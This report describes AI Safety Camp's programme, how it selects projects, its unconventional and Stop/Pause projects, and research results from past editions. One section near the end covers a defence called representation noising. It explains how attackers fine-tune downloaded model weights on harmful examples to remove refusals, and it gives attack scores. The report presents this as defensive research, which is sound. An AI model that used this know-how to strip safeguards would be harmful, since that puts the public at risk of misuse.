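# AI Safety Camp's openness to unconventional research and to projects that aim to stop AI

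## What AI Safety Camp is and what counts as unconventional there

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which volunteer teams spend about three months on projects that aim to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of the field of AI safety, whose members work to prevent harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. The camp first ran in 2018 and finished its 11th edition in April 2026. Most of its projects are research, and some of this research rests on premises that few people in the field accept. Since the 9th edition, in early 2024, the camp has also hosted a separate group of projects that try to restrict, pause or stop AI development.

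In its call for project leads for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp said it aimed to ensure that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all". It invited projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, as well as work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. The camp has a reason to recruit campaigners because it also counts it as a success if nobody builds a dangerous system, whereas a programme that only wanted AI to be safe could leave campaigning to others.

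### How the camp works

A project lead submits a proposal, gets comments from the organisers and revises the plan. The organisers then decide which proposals to host. Among other things, they consider whether each has a credible theory of change, a chain of steps by which the project's success would make the world safer. Once the projects are public, people apply to join them, and each lead reads the applications and picks a team.

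Team members meet every week and otherwise set their own hours. The camp now expects 10 hours a week from everyone, twice the minimum for the 9th edition. People may apply to as many projects as they like but can join only one. In a comment under the announcement of the 10th edition, AI Safety Camp said it set this limit because people who had joined more than one team usually ran out of time and dropped out of one.

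These hours limit what a project can achieve. The 11th edition gave teams 14 weeks, so a member who worked the minimum of 10 hours a week put in about 140 hours. AI Safety Camp counted 130 participants in 26 projects in the 9th edition, an average of five per project. At that rate, a team of five contributes about 700 hours, or a little over four months of one full-time researcher's work, and it spends some of that time getting to know the subject and each other.

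The camp also differs from the field's selective full-time programmes. The best known is MATS. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), cleverhack's directory of routes into AI research, describes it as 12 weeks of full-time work with a mentor from a major lab and a stipend of $1,250 a week. A research lead at the camp needs some research experience, but a year of a PhD or participation in a previous edition of the camp is enough. When the camp called for leads for its 11th edition, it had no money for stipends and said that any money it later found would go only to participants living in low-income countries.

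AI Safety Camp reaches people whom full-time programmes may miss. In a March 2026 fundraising appeal, the camp pointed to newcomers from law and hardware design and from countries such as India. Erik Leklem, a participant in the 11th edition, commented on the camp's fundraising page that it had helped prompt a move from a US government career in national security to AI safety.

The last three editions were of roughly similar size:

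| Edition | Period | Projects | Projects to restrict, pause or stop AI | Minimum hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | January–April 2024 | 29 advertised, 26 under way | 4 advertised | 5 |
| 10th | January–April 2025 | 32 advertised | 5 advertised | 10 |
| 11th | January–April 2026 | 27 public | 5 to 10, depending on the definition | 10 |

The counts are not all comparable. At least two of the 32 projects in the 10th edition still lacked a lead when applications opened, and could not go ahead without one. The range for the 11th edition comes from two ways of counting. AI Safety Camp wrote on a donation page that the number of Stop/Pause projects was doubling to 10. Its November 2025 project list opens with five projects on slowing or stopping AI, followed by five on policy and the conduct of AI companies, including one on the psychological risks of chatbots. The figure of 10 probably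 covers both groups.

### Who runs it

Linda Linsefors, Remmelt Ellen and Robert Kralisch signed the call for projects for the 10th edition, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (2024). According to AI Safety Camp's funding case for the 11th edition, Ellen took the Stop/Pause AI projects and Kralisch took conceptual and technical research, while Linsefors, who had gone back to research, stayed on as an adviser.

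Proposals to stop AI go to Ellen, an organiser who expects attempts to control advanced AI to fail. Ellen's profile on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the name Remmelt, links to an explainer on why artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) could not be controlled enough to stay safe.

The 12th edition is due in early 2027, and Kralisch and Ellen appear to be running it. The March 2026 appeal for this edition named Kralisch as the contact for research and Ellen for Stop/Pause projects. They hoped to hire another organiser if donations reached their higher target of $180,000. They also wanted to start projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development". On 4 November 2026, the cleverhack directory listed the camp's team applications as open from 13 to 29 November. The directory does not number the edition, but the dates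 fit the camp's calendar, since the 11th edition took team applications from 1 to 23 November 2025 and started on 10 January. If the dates held, project leads were choosing their teams in early December 2026.

### From mainstream to unconventional

AI Safety Camp does not divide its projects into mainstream and unconventional ones. The web page for its *11th edition* lists a range of views about how hard AI safety is. The most optimistic is that aligning an AI with any one human "seems not too hard", which leaves the work of aligning it with all humans and preventing misuse. The most pessimistic is that keeping a fully autonomous AI safe is "literally impossible", so people should make sure no one ever builds one. The organisers add a view outside this range, that "We don't know WTF we're doing" and so some basic research is in order. They tell applicants that the projects rest on different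 assumptions and ask them to decide which to believe in.

Here, a project is mainstream if most funders and established researchers in AI safety share its assumptions and methods at the time, and unconventional, or heterodox, if they do not. The distinction is a matter of degree.

Interpretability research, which examines the inside of a neural network to explain how it arrives at its output, is clearly mainstream. In the 11th edition, Konstantinos Krampis proposed gathering large numbers of attribution graphs, which map the internal steps a model takes from prompt to answer, and having AI agents search them for recurring patterns. The project builds on a technique that the AI company Anthropic had published, so the team did not have to persuade anyone that the general approach was worth trying.

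Evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or tendencies, are just as well established, and AI companies rely on them in their own safety policies. Jan Batzner's project in the 10th edition aimed to build better tests for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yuqi Sun's project in the 11th looked for an efficient way to bring out rare and possibly catastrophic behaviour in AI agents before it appears in use.

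Agent foundations has a smaller following. Its researchers use mathematics to study goal-directed systems in general, and spend little time testing the models that companies sell today. For example, Abram Demski asked in his 10th edition project, *Understanding Trust*, which of an AI's properties would survive if it rewrote itself or built a successor. A set of properties "tiles" if, whenever both the original system and its successor have them, any further self-modification is certain to leave them unchanged. If the properties that make an AI safe could be shown to tile, an AI that had them would keep them through every rewrite. Most people in the field would agree that this is a real question, but they are less likely to agree that an answer would apply to today's neural networks or come in time.

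Three other projects at the camp, none of which involves campaigning, pursued research that even fewer people work on. Johannes C. Mayer, also in the 10th edition, wanted to design the algorithms for intelligence by hand instead of training neural networks, so that people could reason about the result. Sahil, who led a project in the 11th edition with Demski and another co-lead, explored an argument that AI systems will struggle to stay coherent in thought and action, perhaps for years, even as they become more intelligent. The project's summary warned readers about its unusual style. Matt Farr's team worked on the possibility that AI systems will eventually propose new AI designs that can't be understood with existing interpretability tools.

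The uncontrollability thesis is more unconventional. It holds that nobody could ever control a fully autonomous, self-maintaining AI well enough to keep it safe for humans. In the 10th edition, Ellen led a project to turn Forrest Landry's version of this argument into a mathematical proof. Proof is a respectable method, but the conclusion is unusual because, if it is right, no amount of alignment research could make such an AI safe.

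Direct campaigning is unconventional in a different way, because a team may hold fairly ordinary beliefs about the risks of AI but do work that few researchers would recognise as research. In Finn's project in the 11th edition, for example, the team planned to contact and unite hundreds of people and organisations already campaigning against harms from AI, such as artists, teachers and religious leaders. It would be enough for team members to think that companies are moving faster than safety research, even if they did not believe that control is impossible.

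Unconventional assumptions and unconventional methods need different tests. A reader can check Landry's argument for errors without having a view on protest, and can judge whether an outreach campaign won allies without deciding whether AGI is controllable. Some projects combine research methods with a campaigning purpose and need both tests. Will Petillo's project in the 11th edition modeled the feedback loops that might lead to an international treaty pausing AI development, in order to give strategic advice to the movements that want one.

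### PauseAI, Stop AI and the camp's own projects

The camp's "Stop/Pause AI" heading is easy to confuse with the names of two activist organisations. One of them, PauseAI, is a volunteer movement with national chapters. Felix De Simone, who led one of its projects at the camp, described it in the 10th edition's project list as a global grassroots organisation seeking a worldwide moratorium on developing dangerous AI systems. Its volunteers lobby elected officials and talk to the public.

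Stop AI, a separate group in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and trains organisers in nonviolent resistance. In the project summary that AI Safety Camp published for its 11th edition, Stop AI argued that no experiment done before a superintelligence is built could show that it will stay safe forever. It added that perpetual control is as impossible as perpetual motion. This claim is a form of the uncontrollability thesis.

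In the short run, both organisations want companies to stop building ever more powerful systems. But a pause can end if researchers find a way to make the technology safe, whereas Stop AI's ban would be permanent.

Stop/Pause AI is a category of projects in the camp's own programme, and neither PauseAI nor Stop AI runs the camp. Some of the projects serve one of the two groups. Chris Gerrby's project in the 10th edition was to write a growth strategy for PauseAI, and in the 11th a lead named Yakko proposed to recruit local organisers for Stop AI. Other projects had different purposes. Marcel Mir Teijeiro's was to create a course on how companies and authoritarian governments could use AI to exploit gaps in intellectual property, privacy and liability law. An applicant could work on that course without supporting a pause or a ban.

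### Why the date matters

A project that looks eccentric one year may look ordinary a few years later, and the camp's own headings have changed too. For the 9th edition, the organisers called the campaigning group "To not build uncontrollable AI" and described its purpose as restricting reckless corporate scaling, "given controllability limits". By the 10th edition, the heading was "Stop/Pause AI", which states a goal without tying it to uncontrollability or any other reason. The organisers had put the project on Landry's argument in another category, with the projects that evaluate risks from AI.

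Opinion outside the camp has moved as well. In *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, Hernandez (2026) wrote in October that "AI safety has gone mainstream", and cited the first bill to ban superintelligent AI as the British example of a policy success. Stop AI had asked for such a ban at the camp a year earlier. This evidence is limited, because introducing a bill is a long way from passing one, and legislators are not the researchers and funders whose views decide what is mainstream in AI safety. It also doesn't show whether more researchers now accept the uncontrollability thesis. But the shift means that a fair judgement of the camp's choices has to compare each project with what the field believed when the organisers accepted it, not with what it believes now.

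## How a project gets accepted

AI Safety Camp chooses projects based on a written plan, and any one organiser can approve a plan. The organisers disagree about whether anyone could make advanced AI safe, and they agreed to this rule because they think a mix of projects is worthwhile, even if some organisers dislike some of the projects. An unusual or bad idea therefore needs only one organiser's support.

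### From proposal to team

The call for project leads for the 11th edition went out on 6 September 2025, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* index of posts, and applicants had until 28 September to send proposals. They could propose someone else's idea if they cited it and understood why it was worth working on. Each person could send two proposals but lead only one project. The organisers had set no limit on proposals in the previous year's call, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* (2024).

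The new limit may have had to do with the organisers' time. Linsefors wrote in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) that the camp gives individual feedback on every proposal, and that this is the biggest bottleneck in the system.

AI Safety Camp provides a template for the plan. One version uses projects from the 9th edition as examples, so it probably dates from the 10th. The applicant starts with a summary of 50 to 200 words, then sets out the project's steps, what could go wrong, a backup plan, and what the team will produce by the end. Another section covers how the project might make the world worse. The applicant also explains what would have to be true of AGI, or of human society, for the theory of change to work. An unconventional premise would go there.

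The camp tells leads to write all this with a potential team member in mind, and it publishes the final version. Organisers deciding whether to host a project therefore read much the same document as newcomers deciding whether to join it.

Everyone who applied on time for the 11th edition could count on at least one call with someone from the camp. The organiser whose ideas best fitted the proposal then helped the applicant improve it, mainly by commenting on the document. The camp also planned to ask former project leads and a few other trusted people for comments. Applicants had three weeks to revise, until 19 October, and the organisers judged only the revised plan.

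This matching is a sensible way to improve a plan, since an organiser who knows agent foundations will give better advice on it than one who doesn't. It also means the organiser who best understands an unusual proposal is often the one most likely to sympathise with it.

The camp published the accepted projects on 1 November, a week later than planned. People who wanted to join a team could name the projects they preferred or fill out one generic application for all of them. Leads then had until 21 December to choose their teams.

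In earlier editions the camp reviewed these applications itself, which took more time than any other part of running it. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp* (2023), the organisers wrote that reviewers were often unsure how well an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Project leads usually had a clear idea of whom they wanted to work with.

Leads have a lot of freedom in this choice. In the 11th edition, one lead wanted to find ways for consumers to pressure AI companies. Because the aim was to align companies with the values of most humans, the listing on AI Safety Camp's website said the project was "not open to rationalists, transhumanists, etc." Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, the forum where the camp advertises.

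### What the organisers look for

The organisers judge a revised plan on its theory of change, its fit with the camp's format, its downside risk, and the person leading it.

Unconventional research can pass the first test because the test is conditional on the applicant's assumptions. In a comment under AI Safety Camp's January 2024 funding appeal, Linsefors described accepting any project with a reasonable plan, a downside that was not too large, and a theory of change "under some reasonable and self consistent assumptions". An organiser who follows this approach assumes the applicant's premises are true, unless they are unreasonable, and asks whether the project's success would then make the world safer.

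Ellen's project aims to turn the uncontrollability thesis into a mathematical proof. Linsefors thinks that alignment is probably possible, and so presumably doubts that a sound proof exists. But if someone found one, governments and companies would have a strong reason not to build the systems it covered. An organiser can therefore approve the project without believing its conclusion.

A lot depends on what counts as "reasonable", which the camp's criteria do not define, so each organiser has to decide. Linsefors said the one thing to filter hard for was whether a lead had really thought about AI risk and why the plan could make a difference. Linsefors ran a stream of projects and discussed this with every lead in it. Such a conversation can screen out people who have not thought their idea through, but it is less likely to identify someone who has thought about it for years and is wrong.

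The second test is whether a remote team can do the work in about three months. The camp advises people with very ambitious projects to pick a smaller goal for the programme. For example, Dr Waku, one of the leads introduced in *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025), planned a YouTube channel of short videos about the risk of losing control of AI. The project aimed to reach 1,000 subscribers, enough to start earning money, and to find a way of working that could keep the channel going. Anyone, whatever their view of the risk, can check the subscriber count when the camp ends.

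The camp's one firm rule on downside risk is that it will not accept a project that the organisers expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety. This is sensible for technical research, since a team that learns how a model reasons may also learn how to make it reason better. The rule is less helpful for judging a campaign, which is unlikely to make AI more capable but might embarrass other people who work on safety. For campaigns, the organisers have to ask the broader question of whether the project could make the world worse.

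The last test is whether the lead has the necessary skills, commitment and time. Linsefors raised the worry that inexperienced leads would be directing inexperienced participants, and answered that a lead is not a mentor. A lead has to plan and run a single project, which is easier than giving junior researchers general guidance. The camp helps with the plan and requires leads to work on the project alongside their teams.

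Research leads need some research experience, and an internship at an AI safety organisation is enough. Someone who wants to lead a project to stop harmful AI must have overseen work in the same area before, or send a solid plan to recruit and rely on teammates who have. The camp's example is that a person who wants to organise tech workers to bargain collectively needs experience of doing so.

For the 9th edition, the camp asked all leads for research experience, including those who wanted to run campaigns. The newer standard is better, because a year of a PhD is little evidence of whether someone can organise workers. The alternative, recruiting experienced teammates, is harder to enforce because the organisers accept the project before the lead has a team.

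Ellen faced this problem in the 9th edition with a project to assess campaigns for communicating the harms of AI to the US Congress. Ellen wrote in the same January 2024 discussion that the project was "on the edge". After a few calls with the lead, Ellen accepted it on the condition that the lead recruit people with expertise in policy communication, which the lead did. The team was also meant to assess campaigns, not run one, which limited the risk.

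Later that year, Ellen described a personal standard in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* (2024). Projects should be well scoped, aim to "robustly help pause/stop AI", and show consideration for other communities' concerns about AI. An applicant can meet this standard without sharing Ellen's reasons for wanting to pause or stop AI.

### One organiser is enough

In January 2025, during the 10th edition, Linsefors explained the rule that each of the three organisers could accept any project they liked, and all three would then support it in their role as organisers. In the 9th edition, Linsefors and Ellen ran separate streams, and each chose the projects for their own. The camp does not appear to have changed the rule for the 11th edition.

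According to Linsefors, project leads mostly run their own projects once they are accepted, and the organisers are only lightly involved. If the organisers miss a problem in the plan before they accept a project, they may not get another good chance to deal with it.

Linsefors defended the rule partly out of uncertainty. After trying many ideas in AI safety and changing position several times, Linsefors did not trust any one view enough to select projects by it, and thought neglected ideas deserved a trial. Linsefors also thought the Stop/Pause projects made sense, but for different reasons from Ellen's. Even if alignment is possible, Linsefors reasoned, researchers need more time to solve it, so slowing AI down is useful as long as the side effects are not too bad.

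The rule also protects conventional research. According to Linsefors, Ellen is interested only in projects that aim to stop AI progress. If both organisers had needed to approve every project in the 9th edition, Ellen could have blocked most of them, because most were in Linsefors's stream.

Some critics suspected that Ellen's views had lowered the quality of the camp's projects. Linsefors replied in January 2025 that Ellen had so far accepted nothing that Linsefors would have rejected. This is useful evidence because Linsefors disagrees with Ellen about alignment and knew the projects well. It suggests that requiring Linsefors's approval too would not have excluded any project Ellen accepted up to the 10th edition.

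But Linsefors would accept almost any project worth a try, and so would seldom want to reject a colleague's choice. A stricter reviewer might have turned down some of those choices. Linsefors also described Ellen as a friend. In the same discussion, Linsefors acknowledged that not every organiser liked every project the others accepted, though an organiser can dislike a project and still think it should go ahead. Linsefors made these remarks before the 11th edition, when the number of Stop/Pause projects rose.

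For that edition, Kralisch gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19 (61%), according to AI Safety Camp's donation page. This is a fairly high rate, but people had already improved these plans with the camp's help. The rate also doesn't show how the camp treats unconventional ideas, because the 12 unsuccessful proposals could have had strange premises, poor plans or leads with too little time.

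The donation page has no such rate for Ellen. Kralisch's 19 projects and the 10 Stop/Pause projects add up to 29, two more than the camp listed publicly. Two may have dropped out or stayed private.

As Linsefors described it, the rule has no exception for a project that an organiser wants to lead, such as Ellen's project on uncontrollability in the 10th edition. A second opinion would be most valuable in such a case, because the person who can accept the project also proposed it.

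### An illustration with three judges

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference it makes if one organiser's yes is enough. Suppose three organisers judge every proposal independently. One proposal is a good idea that the field has neglected, and each organiser would accept it with probability 0.3. Another would do harm, and each would accept it by mistake with probability 0.2.

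If one yes is enough, the good project fails only when all three organisers reject it. This has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the project gets in about 66% of the time. Under a majority vote, it needs at least two acceptances. The probability of exactly two is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189, and the probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, for a total of about 22%. The same calculations for the harmful project give 49% if one yes is enough and 10% under a majority vote.

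| Who decides | Good, neglected project gets in | Harmful project gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One organiser alone | 30% | 20% |
| Three organisers, one yes is enough | 66% | 49% |
| Three organisers, majority vote | 22% | 10% |

Compared with a majority vote, the one-yes rule raises the good project's chance of acceptance by 44 percentage points and the harmful one's by 38. Whether the one-yes rule is better overall depends on how common each kind of project is and how much good or harm it would do. If the camp received equal numbers of both, the one-yes rule would be better if the average harmful project did less than about 1.15 times as much harm as the average good project did good. If good projects were three times as common, that limit would rise to about 3.4 times.

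A project that produces nothing is well within these limits, but a campaign that did lasting damage to other people's work might exceed them. This is a reason to ask for a second approval when a project could hurt people outside the camp, while keeping the current rule for most research.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each estimates its value with some error. If they all act on their own estimates, the action goes ahead even if only one person overestimates its value, so it happens more often than it should. The problem gets worse as the group grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position give weight to what the others think before they act, for example by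 discussing the matter or taking a vote.

The camp fits this description only in part. Each organiser can accept a proposal, but usually only one, matched to it by subject, judges it. The first row of the table is therefore closer to what happens than the second, and an applicant does not get three chances to find a supporter.

The matching creates its own bias, though. Suppose one organiser would have a 60% chance of accepting a proposal and the other two would each have a 10% chance. If the camp picked the judge at random, the proposal would get in about 27% of the time, compared with 60% if it always went to the sympathetic organiser and 12% under a majority vote.

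The model also assumes that the organisers judge projects independently, but they work together and apply the same criteria. If they tend to agree, the choice of rule matters less, because a project that one of them accepts would probably have won a vote anyway. The model assumes that proposals are fixed, too, but an organiser can ask for changes. For example, Ellen made the Congress project conditional on recruiting the right people, to make a doubtful project less risky. A simple count of yes and no votes would not include such a condition.

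### Can applicants judge for themselves?

Linsefors defended this loose filter by arguing that participants can decide for themselves whether a project is worth their time. "Our participants are adults, and we treat them as such," Linsefors wrote in January 2024. The camp does its best to explain what it offers and requires leads to publish enough detail for people to judge a project. On this view, a weak project does little harm, since people who see that it is weak will not join it.

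If a project attracts a team of five, the team spends about 700 hours on it. If each of the 10 Stop/Pause projects in the 11th edition had a team of that size and all of them had failed, the teams would have lost about 7,000 hours, or roughly three and a half years of full-time work. Each member of a failed team would also have given up a place on another project.

Some of that time would still be useful, because a team can learn a lot from an experiment that fails. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), Linsefors argued that people should expect less from the projects' direct results than from what participants learn and whom they meet. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the 2021–22 edition, said in the January 2024 discussion that, at worst, participants find out they dislike one kind of AI safety research while regularly talking to others who are curious about the field.

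This defence works better for some failures than for others. A team whose experiment gives no clear result has still practised designing and running one, but a team that spends 14 weeks building on a mistaken argument may become more convinced of it. Newcomers would have the most trouble noticing the mistake, because they have seen little other research to compare the work with.

Linsefors reported that one person from the previous edition regretted joining and thought they could have learned more by spending the time differently, but also that former participants regularly said in person how useful the camp had been. Neither is strong evidence, because disappointed people may not get in touch and an organiser is most likely to meet people who stay in the field.

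A newcomer can judge some things about a project more easily than others. The public listing for Finn's project in the 11th edition, which aimed to unite groups campaigning against harms from AI, made clear that team members would find suitable people, look up their contact details and send them emails or direct messages. A newcomer could easily tell whether they would like doing that for 10 hours a week. The listing gave much less detail on how "a united front" would change what AI companies do, which matters more to whether the project was worth doing.

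Another project in the same edition planned to simulate markets in permits for large AI training runs. According to the theory of change in its summary, better-designed permit markets would make limits on computing power easier to enforce, which would reduce the pressure to build bigger systems unsafely. An applicant can follow this reasoning and look for weak steps, but they would need to know the field to judge whether regulators would ever adopt such permits or whether someone has already done the same work better.

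Newcomers also can't easily tell how many experts share a project's premise. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, worried in the January 2024 discussion that people new to AI safety might not realise how fringe some of the views behind the campaigning projects were. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good on balance.

The camp warns applicants that its projects rest on different assumptions. But for the 11th edition it also told them that every project had "a plausible theory of change, under some reasonable assumptions", which a beginner could take as an endorsement. The lead writes the plan and naturally wants people to join. With little effort, the camp could add a sentence or two to each listing with the best-known objection to the project's main premise, written by someone who agrees with the objection.

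Participants can only accept risks to themselves, however well informed they are. If they agree to spend 140 hours on a project that may fail, the organisers have good reason to let them try. But their agreement doesn't justify accepting a project that might harm people who never agreed to take part, so the organisers have to judge that risk themselves.

### A stricter check for the 12th edition

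In its March 2026 appeal for the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp said it intended to include "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions during the application process". It expected this to give participants stronger research intuitions as well as practical experience. During the 11th edition, the organisers had asked for money to free up time to help applicants examine their core assumptions.

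It is unclear what this has meant in practice. If the camp kept to the dates in the cleverhack directory, the organisers chose the projects by mid-November 2026, so any new check has already happened. They do not appear to have published new criteria or described how they tested anyone's assumptions.

The change could be small, with organisers asking harder questions in their calls and comments but accepting the same projects as before. Or they might now reject plans whose premises they find weak, instead of granting those premises for the sake of argument. Some unconventional research of the kind accepted in earlier editions would then be rejected. The check may not cover the Stop/Pause projects, since AI Safety Camp mentioned only research assumptions. An acceptance rate well below the 11th edition's 61% would suggest a stricter filter, but no one could tell whether weak assumptions were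 the cause unless the organisers gave their reasons for rejecting proposals.

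## What the camp's unconventional research has produced

AI Safety Camp's loose selection of projects makes sense only if some that a stricter programme would reject turn out well, and a few have. One grew into an organisation that works on European AI standards, and two led to papers at major machine-learning conferences. Others ended with talks, an unfinished dataset or a new plan. The best-documented successful projects took an unusual approach to a problem the field already recognised, and tested that approach with ordinary experiments.

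### The case for trying neglected ideas

In the January 2024 discussion of AI Safety Camp's funding, Linsefors described choosing projects by a "lets try everything" approach. Linsefors saw a significant chance that nobody has thought of the solution to alignment yet, and argued that the only way to find such a solution is to let people follow their own ideas, without someone at the top deciding which are worth pursuing.

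The argument depends partly on how well anyone can predict which projects will succeed. A year later, on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, Linsefors was not surprised that an outsider might find most of the projects unimpressive, but expected outsiders to disagree about which ones were good. If they disagree a lot, a panel's ranking is a poor guide to what will succeed, and the camp loses little by not ranking. But they may still agree on which projects are worst, so the argument supports setting a low bar for projects more than it supports having no bar.

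Selection can also favour familiar ideas. Programmes such as MATS match newcomers with established researchers, so the projects tend to grow out of the researchers' existing work. The camp takes proposals from people with no reputation in the field. Tristan Williams led a project in the 9th edition, but doubted having had enough experience to lead one at SPAR, another research programme. The camp judged Williams's application largely on the idea.

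Working without a mentor is a disadvantage, but it may be a smaller one in AI safety than elsewhere. Linsefors argued in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that senior AI safety researchers have less know-how to pass on than those in a mature science such as physics. Linsefors also wanted some junior people to try their own ideas for the sake of exploration.

Finally, failed projects take little time. At 10 hours a week each, the members of 26 five-person teams work about 18,000 hours over an edition, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person. If 25 of the projects produced nothing, the remaining one would have to be worth all nine years for the edition to be worthwhile. Few research papers are worth that much work, but a lasting organisation or a widely adopted method could be.

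Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who criticised the camp in the January 2024 discussion, agreed that a few successes account for most of the value in research, but saw this as a reason to doubt the camp. If the most talented applicants go to MATS or straight to AI companies, the camp may have few big successes to make up for its failures. Kwa also pointed out that people have found it hard to choose useful directions in alignment without experiments to guide them, and that many of the camp's projects are conceptual.

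Linsefors replied that this would make the camp pointless only if selective programmes were perfect at spotting talent. They are not, since some people join the camp first and get into MATS later.

### Representation noising

Domenic Rosati's project in the 9th edition assumed that an attacker already has the model. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on harmful examples until it stops refusing. When the project began in early 2024, few researchers had tried to build a defence that would still work after the developer had lost all control of the model.

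Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argued that ordinary safety training leaves the harmful knowledge in place and only steers the model around it, which is why fine-tuning brings it back so quickly. Their defence changes the model before release. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, a "representation", which the next layer uses. The team trained the model to minimise

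stability + α × noise − β × ascent.

The stability term is the model's error on harmless text, so minimising it preserves the model's useful abilities. The ascent term is the model's error on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training increases this error. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, and minimising it removes information an attacker could use to rebuild the harmful behaviour. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

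The team then attacked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Attack | No defence | Defence without the noise term | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
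| 10,000 examples, high learning rate | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. The third column shows that without the noise term, the defence failed against all but the weakest attack. The model's general abilities hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and it could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

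The defence also held when the team left five types of harm, such as violence and invasion of privacy, out of the defensive training and then attacked with them. But Rosati and colleagues reported that it failed when the attack used harmful questions from a different dataset, and that stronger attacks with carefully chosen settings could also defeat it. These are serious limits, because a real attacker is unlikely to use the same dataset as the defender.

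In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put several defences, including representation noising, through harsher tests on a newer Llama model. They measured how quickly fine-tuning could restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology. With representation noising, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took about 510 steps and still recovered only part of the knowledge. At the four higher rates, 30 to 40 steps raised the model's score from 33% to more than 60%. The team also proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, though this makes the model somewhat larger.

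Representation noising therefore does not solve the problem, but it helped open up a line of research. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat "immunization" before an attack as a standard kind of defence. They also found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks at another.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the camp. Rosati worked at Dalhousie University in Canada, and the 2024 paper's acknowledgements list Canadian research funders but not the camp. The benefit to junior members of the team is clearer. Kai Williams, one of the paper's authors, wrote on the camp's fundraising page that the camp had been a way into AI safety that Williams would probably not have had otherwise. Another author, Lukasz Bartoszcze, led a project in the camp's next edition.

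### Networks built to be read

Most interpretability researchers try to explain finished models. Alice Rigg's team in the 9th edition instead worked on changing the network's design to make it easier to understand. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, had suggested a suitable design, called a bilinear layer, in 2023.

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes each result through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. This function makes it hard to work out what the layer will do from its weights alone. So researchers usually run many texts through the model and look for patterns in its activity, but they may miss behaviour that those texts don't trigger.

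A bilinear layer leaves the function out. It multiplies the input x by two sets of weights, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together, element by element. Any output of the layer can then be written as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern that the layer detects, v·x measures how well the input matches it, and λ determines how much a match raises or lowers the output. A standard calculation called eigendecomposition gives the patterns and their λ values directly from the weights. If a few λ values are large and the rest are close to zero, a person can understand the output by looking at only the few patterns with large values.

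*Weight-based Decomposition* made an early case for this method in June 2024. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues then tested it more widely in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the most important patterns looked like pen strokes. Networks from separate training runs learned patterns with a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. The team could discard all but a handful of the patterns with almost no loss of accuracy.

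The method also worked to some extent on language. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, the team found a mechanism that reverses the sentiment of the word after "not", so that "not" followed by a bad word makes a good one more likely, and vice versa. Two patterns were enough to predict one feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was a good one, but in models with up to 16 layers, two patterns gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the features they examined.

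The models were tiny compared with commercial ones. In deeper models, the method also needs a list of meaningful outputs to explain, which the team got by running data through the model, so it only partly solves the problem it was meant to solve. A company would have to build its models with bilinear layers from the start, because the method doesn't work on existing ones. Switching seems to reduce performance only a little, though. In the team's tests, bilinear layers did as well as a common alternative given the same training time, and slightly worse given the same amount of data.

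Pearce and colleagues thank the camp, where they say the work "first started", and MATS, which supported Pearce and Rigg while they continued it. This matches the pattern Linsefors had described, in which the camp gave people a start and a more selective programme took them on later. The camp can therefore claim only part of the credit.

Rigg came back for the 10th edition planning to answer as many basic questions about bilinear models as possible. The proposal called the earlier result one of the most important in the field. But the team's published summary describes work on Gemma 2, a conventional model from Google, and doesn't mention bilinear networks. In that work, the team could not get one method past the training stage, and another set of experiments was inconclusive.

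### Writing standards for the EU

AI Standards Lab grew out of a project in the camp's 8th edition, in 2023. Linsefors calls it a favourite example of a team that stayed together after the camp. The European Union's AI Act sets broad legal duties for companies, and technical standards spell out how to meet them. This work was unusual because few people in AI safety were doing it and because volunteers are an unlikely source of technical standards, though its premises were conventional.

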